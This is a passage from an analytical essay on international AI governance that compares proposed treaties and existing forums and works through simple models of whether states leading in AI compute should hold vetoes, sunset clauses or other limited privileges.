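| Forethought, 2026 | The United States, with 52% of the equity; eight other founders, by name | The United States can block everything and decide most things alone | The proposal fails; outside training above the threshold stays banned | Two-thirds of the votes; new terms within five years of AGI or by 2045 |
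| Plan A, 2026 | The United States and China, by bargaining power | Whatever their threats can prevent | More bargaining, and in the extreme the loss of both sides' compute | Also by bargaining |

None of these four plans would have members remeasure compute every few years. If India overtook China in compute, it would gain no votes under the two drafts that ban superintelligence. Under Forethought's plan, it could buy more equity, but only from the 23% available to later investors. It might do better under Plan A if it could use its chips to make a credible threat.

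Taiwan's factories make almost all the leading chips, but it would get few privileges under any of these proposals because of China's objections. It isn't a UN member, so it couldn't hold one of the five permanent seats. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear material, which would give it duties but no vote.

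### The forums that already exist

Governments have so far created only forums for advice and discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has forty experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality. They summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue brings together governments and others with an interest in AI. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

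Neither body gives any state a reserved seat or a veto. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, which has the most compute, lost the vote but gave up very little, because the panel can't order it to do anything.

The United States and China have a separate forum. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in their statement. It has the same members as the council that Scher and colleagues propose, but it has no inspectors and sets no limits on training. Neither country needs a veto, since the forum can do nothing without both of them and either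 can stop attending.

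## Should the states that lead in computing power receive permanent privileges?

A body that could limit AI training or send inspectors would need a voting rule, unlike the dialogue between the United States and China. The two countries would probably ask for a veto before joining, and other states would have to decide whether to grant it, and for how long.

### Why a leader might refuse to join without a veto

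An agreement binds only the states that join it. Scher and colleagues think a halt to AI progress has to cover every country, and that the United States and China together could bring in or hold back nearly all the others. They acknowledge that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead in AI and that its inspections could expose sensitive information. An American government would be very unlikely to accept these terms if other countries could outvote it on how the agreement worked.

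The Soviet Union made such a refusal when it rejected the Baruch Plan, partly because it would have lost its veto over punishments for atomic violations. The United States also has an alternative to a global body. In November 2026 it and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). (VOA uses "SI", short for super intelligence, to mean AI.) President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported.

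A simple inequality describes the leader's choice. It joins if:

B − qL ≥ O

A state that leads in computing power gains B from a body that works, but there is a chance q that the other members outvote it on something vital, in which case it loses L. If its best alternative to joining is worth O, it joins only if B − qL is at least O. With invented values of 10 for B, 20 for L and 4 for O, it joins only if q is at most 0.3.

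A veto cuts q to zero, but it also blocks decisions the body needs. If half of those decisions fail, B falls to 5.

| Rule | Value of joining | Does the leader join? |
|---|---|---|
| No veto, q = 0.1 | 8 | Yes |
| No veto, q = 0.3 | 4 | Just |
| No veto, q = 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Vetoes, half the needed decisions fail | 5 | Yes |
| Vetoes, 70% of the needed decisions fail | 3 | No |

With these numbers, a leader that expects to lose fewer than a quarter of the vital votes does better in a body without vetoes. Having a veto changes whether it joins only when q is above 0.3. If more than 60% of the needed decisions fail, the leader stays out even with a veto.

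A leader seldom blocks decisions it gains from, so most of the fall in B comes from the other leader's veto. Washington and Beijing would each be best off as the only veto holder, but neither would accept the other in that position, so they would probably end up with two vetoes or none.

A veto is also only one way to satisfy the inequality. Other states could raise B by sharing costs and offering skilled researchers, or lower O. Forethought lists threats that America's partners could make to get it into a joint project, such as withholding chips and chipmaking machines, closing their markets to its AI products, or banning their citizens from working on its AI projects. It concedes that many of these threats are far from likely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe that AGI is close.

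The partners have more to bargain with than they had over satellites in the 1960s. Forethought recounts that European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat at that time, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough. Today the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan for chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands is among the ten signatories of the November declaration.

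A right to leave would lower L. A state that could leave as soon as the others outvoted it would get its outside option, worth 4 in the example, instead of −10. Joining would then be worth at least 4 whatever q is. The participation argument is therefore much weaker for a body that members can easily leave, such as an ordinary inspection agency, than for one that requires departing members to give up their large chip clusters. But a body that a leading state can leave freely will struggle to hold that state to an unwelcome decision.

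It is also hard to know how well a leading state would do without an agreement, and the state has an incentive to exaggerate. The United States, for example, accepted a compromise within five months of its warning at Dumbarton Oaks. Trump's remarks about regulation could be a sincere refusal or an opening position, and his government has continued to discuss AI safety with China.

### What a permanent veto would cost

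Only a state with a lot of compute can do the largest training runs, so the leaders are also the states most able to break a limit on those runs. A veto over inspections and findings would exempt them from the rules when those rules mattered most. Even without a veto, nobody could force inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre, but a veto would let these states block a formal finding against them as well as any punishment. Such a finding could give other members a legal basis for cutting off chips or imposing sanctions, and would alert them that they needed to protect themselves.

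The veto could also outlast the lead that justified it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state has 12% of the world's compute, and that its stock grows by a factor of 1.5 each year while the world's grows by a factor of 2.5. After three years the state would have less than 3% of the world's compute but would still hold a permanent veto.

| Years after joining | State's stock | World's stock | State's share |
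|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| 1 | 18 | 250 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 27 | 625 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 40.5 | 1,562.5 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 91.1 | 9,765.6 | 0.9% |

If the treaty names the state, it keeps its seat and its veto throughout. But its share of computing power is not the only measure that matters, because its stock has more than tripled in three years. If a fixed amount of compute is enough to build something dangerous, the state may be more important to the agreement than it was at the start. By then, though, many other states will also have more than that amount, and a treaty that lists its permanent members by name leaves them out.

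The reason for a privilege can disappear even faster than the holder's lead. Van der Merwe and Hadshar point out that in 1945 governments expected the UN to have a serious army of its own under a Military Staff Committee, which presumably made a veto seem more important. The veto remained even though the committee was effectively defunct by 1948.

The same inequality applies to other states deciding whether to join. Suppose that a middle-sized country would gain 3 from a working body and lose 5 if others outvoted it, and that staying out is worth 1. It joins if q, the probability of being outvoted, is at most 0.4. If the leaders' vetoes halve its gain, it joins only if q is at most 0.1. A veto meant to persuade the leaders to join could therefore deter other states from joining.

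The Security Council's record only partly supports this objection. African states organised open defiance of the sanctions on Libya, but few groups have done anything similar, and hardly any state has refused to join the UN because of the veto. An AI body might have more trouble, because a country that makes essential chips or machines would have more power to refuse than most UN members had in 1945. China may also find a closed council of two hard to defend, because its foreign ministry responded to the American declaration by opposing, in VOA's paraphrase, "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

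### Where 1945 is a poor guide

When the UN was founded, the governments of the five permanent members commanded the armies that the Council was supposed to direct, but most AI compute belongs to private companies. A government can promise to limit these companies' training runs only if its own law lets it enforce the limits. The companies may also press the government to use its veto for commercial reasons, such as to block a safety rule that would delay a product.

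Governments have dealt with private ownership before. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on the satellite system that became Intelsat. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the general public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. But Forethought notes that the American government had developed much of the early satellite technology and owned all the launchers. The government has no comparable control over AI chips.

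Shares of compute can also change much faster than the measures of power that mattered in 1945. Britain's share of world output took 75 years to fall from 7% to 2%, while the imaginary state above loses more than that in two years. If the American stock doubled every year while everyone else's tripled, even the American share could fall from 72% of the world's compute to less than half in under two and a half years. There is little sign of this so far, since the share held by the big American companies has been rising. Still, uncertainty about future shares is a reason not to write today's ranking into a treaty.

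Vetoes should block fewer decisions if two leading states hold them instead of five. If each holder independently approves 90% of proposals, two holders would both approve 81% of them, while five would all approve only 59%. This is the best argument for a council like the one Scher and colleagues propose. In practice, though, the council would work much like a two-country treaty that the rest of the world had also agreed to obey.

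The United States and China have so far preferred informal arrangements. By mid-November 2026, their channel for AI incidents was still not operating. After the Shenzhen summit that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither country had to give the other a veto, but they have no written text to hold each other to.

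An AI body would also need to revise its rules much more often than the UN revises its Charter. Training the open model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would permit in a new training run. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, then after about a year and a half a permitted run could produce an equally capable model. The only enlargement of the Security Council took longer than that, twenty months from the General Assembly's vote to its entry into force.

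A limit on AI that isn't updated grows weaker over time, especially if it covers compute but not research into better training methods. The default outcome when members can't agree on a change therefore matters more in an AI institution than it does at the UN.

### Six ways to limit the privilege

The table rates six remedies by whether the leading states would join, whether the body could act against them, and whether the privilege could end. It includes a permanent veto for comparison.

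| Rule | Will leaders join? | Can the body act against them? | Can the privilege end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent veto | Yes, unless too many decisions fail | No | Only with the holder's consent |
| Reappointment by criterion | Probably, if they qualify easily | Not while they hold a veto | Yes, if outsiders apply an exact test |
| Sunset clause | Probably, if the first term is long enough | Not before the end date | Yes, if it lapses without a vote |
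| Narrow veto | Probably | Yes, outside the protected subjects | Not by this rule alone |
| No vote in one's own case | More likely for inspections than for punishments | Yes | Not by this rule alone |
| Reversed defaults | If they accept the trigger in advance | Yes, at least on paper | Not by this rule alone |
| Amendment without a veto | Doubtful at first | Only by changing the rules | Yes, with enough votes |

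A criterion would replace the list of names with a regular measurement. The treaty could, for example, remove a state's seat if its share of world compute was below 5% in two yearly counts in a row. The imaginary state would be at 4.3% after two years and 2.6% after three, so it would lose its seat after the third count. The drafters would have to choose one measure of compute and have someone other than the sitting members do the counting. Loose tests at the IAEA and the ILO have kept mostly the same states in their seats for decades. Even an exact test could cause disputes. Estimates of China's share fall on both sides of 10%, so if that were the cut-off, whether China got a veto might depend on a guess at the number of smuggled chips.

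A test based on compute also rewards states for acquiring more of it, which is awkward in a body meant to slow AI down. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for fixed voting weights for a similar reason. AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and take over any body that gave each person a vote. The paper concedes that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. A cap on each state's votes, like the 40% cap on the United States in Intelsat, would be a partial answer, because it would limit how much a state could gain by buying more chips and still let a declining state lose votes.

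A narrow veto would cover only decisions that could do a leader serious and lasting harm, such as the use of force against it or the disclosure of its military secrets. Suppose this veto cut L from 20 to 8 and, because it blocked little else, left B at 9. The leader would then join if q were at most 0.625. If it expected to lose half the votes that still mattered to it, joining would be worth 5, the same as joining with a full veto that halved the body's output. The other members would still have a body that could do nearly everything else.

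*Forethought series*, the introduction to a set of notes on a joint AGI project, applies the same idea in reverse and gives America's partners real influence over only a few decisions. In either version, somebody has to decide which subjects are on the list. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think the UN veto was widened less by the Charter itself than by later habits about which questions counted as substantive. A short closed list, with an independent panel to interpret it, would make a similar expansion harder.

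If states couldn't vote in their own case, the body could inspect a leading state against its will. The great powers refused to accept such a rule for enforcement in 1945, and they have mostly ignored the weaker duty to abstain that they did accept. Inspections are a more promising place to start than punishments, because a leading state has less to lose from them and gains the right to have its rival inspected too. The rule wouldn't work in a council of two, because the accuser would decide alone, so the council would need other members.

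Under a reversed default, a protective measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. An AI body's training limit could shrink by two-thirds each year unless the council voted to change the schedule. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. A leading state's veto would then preserve the tightening instead of blocking it. The schedule could easily be wrong. If training methods improved more slowly than the drafters expected, the limit would become needlessly strict, and a leading state that wanted to hold others back could veto any relaxation.

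Allowing amendment without a veto would limit privileges the most, because a large enough majority could remove any of them. It would also worry leading states the most, since the protections that persuaded them to join could disappear a year later. The treaty could reassure these states by protecting their privileges from amendment for the first ten years. Members would still have to agree on what should replace the privileges, as the IAEA's stalled enlargement suggests.

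### Temporary privileges and the problem of renewal

A sunset clause is the most direct remedy for permanent privileges, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes the fullest case for one. It argues that the first project to build AGI might gain such a large lead that it would become a world government in practice. It also argues that designing a good world government in advance is very hard, and that people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. Forethought therefore wants the project's first rules to be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years.

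Its precedent is again Intelsat. European governments accepted American control in 1964 partly because the United States had promised new terms later, by which time everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence to control them. The interim agreement required the United States to call a conference, which opened in February 1969. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, and the new terms took effect in February 1973, ending the temporary arrangement after eight and a half years.

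The obvious objection is that the states in charge will renew their own privileges. According to Forethought, American negotiators tried to extend Intelsat's interim terms for as long as they could. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes the same problem with emergency powers inside states. Roman dictators could serve for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the crisis. In the twentieth century, though, emergency powers often lasted longer than the emergencies. Rost cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who argue that governments build stronger mechanisms for granting such powers than for ending them. A treaty body is in a better position than a parliament facing a dictator, because the members without privileges keep their own armies and can leave.

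Intelsat's other members could wait because delay helped them, but that advantage could disappear with AGI. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance grows. If AGI gave the project as large a lead as Forethought fears, the United States might have little need for other countries' consent when the new terms came due, up to five years later. It would be safer to renegotiate earlier, while other countries could still withhold the chips and machines the project needed.

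Much depends on whether the other governments would refuse a renewal. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a version of the same note posted for discussion, gives a rough calculation of why involving several governments helps. If each of four democratic leaders independently has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, the chance that all four want it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. One reader replied that the design should guard especially against failures that happen together. A 5% chance of a shock that affected all four leaders would raise the total risk to about 5%, some thirty times higher. Another reader objected that nobody has tested elected governments in a situation where officials could seize so much power so quickly.

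The drafters can make renewal harder in advance. The privilege should lapse on its end date unless it is extended by a vote of only the states without it. The body should continue after the privilege lapses, so that a leading state can't threaten the others with its collapse. Article 109 of the UN Charter instead put the burden of changing the veto on its critics.

Even a well-drafted end date can't make a strong state accept less than it could get by leaving. When the date arrives, the leading state compares B − qL with O again, using new values. If its lead has grown, its outside option has probably improved, and the others may have to renew the privilege to keep it in. A state that has lost its lead has less to threaten them with, so a sunset clause would mainly remove privileges from states that had fallen behind. That would still be a large improvement on the Security Council, where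 Britain and France keep the same veto as the United States.

The leader may also give up less than it seems by accepting an end date. If a veto is equally valuable every year, and a government discounts the future at 10% a year, so that 110 next year is worth 100 now, the first ten years account for 61% of the value of a permanent veto. The figure would be lower for a government that expected to decline, because it would want the veto most in the later years. Other governments have the least reason to grant a permanent veto to such a government, though it has the strongest reason to insist on one.

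A leading state has one good argument for a permanent veto. Once it has put its chips under international inspection and closed its secret projects, leaving becomes difficult, and the other members could wait for a temporary veto to expire and then outvote it. The members could address this by letting any state leave without penalty for a year after its privilege ended. A temporary veto over a short list of dangerous decisions, combined with that right to leave, would protect a leading state from most of what it could reasonably fear.

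If the United States or China still refused, the others would have to choose between granting a permanent veto and making an agreement without one of the two countries that matter most. A treaty that bans superintelligence would be pointless if either country stayed out, so a permanent veto might be worth accepting. An agency that certifies companies or shares warnings about accidents could start without the country that refused and let it join later on ordinary terms.
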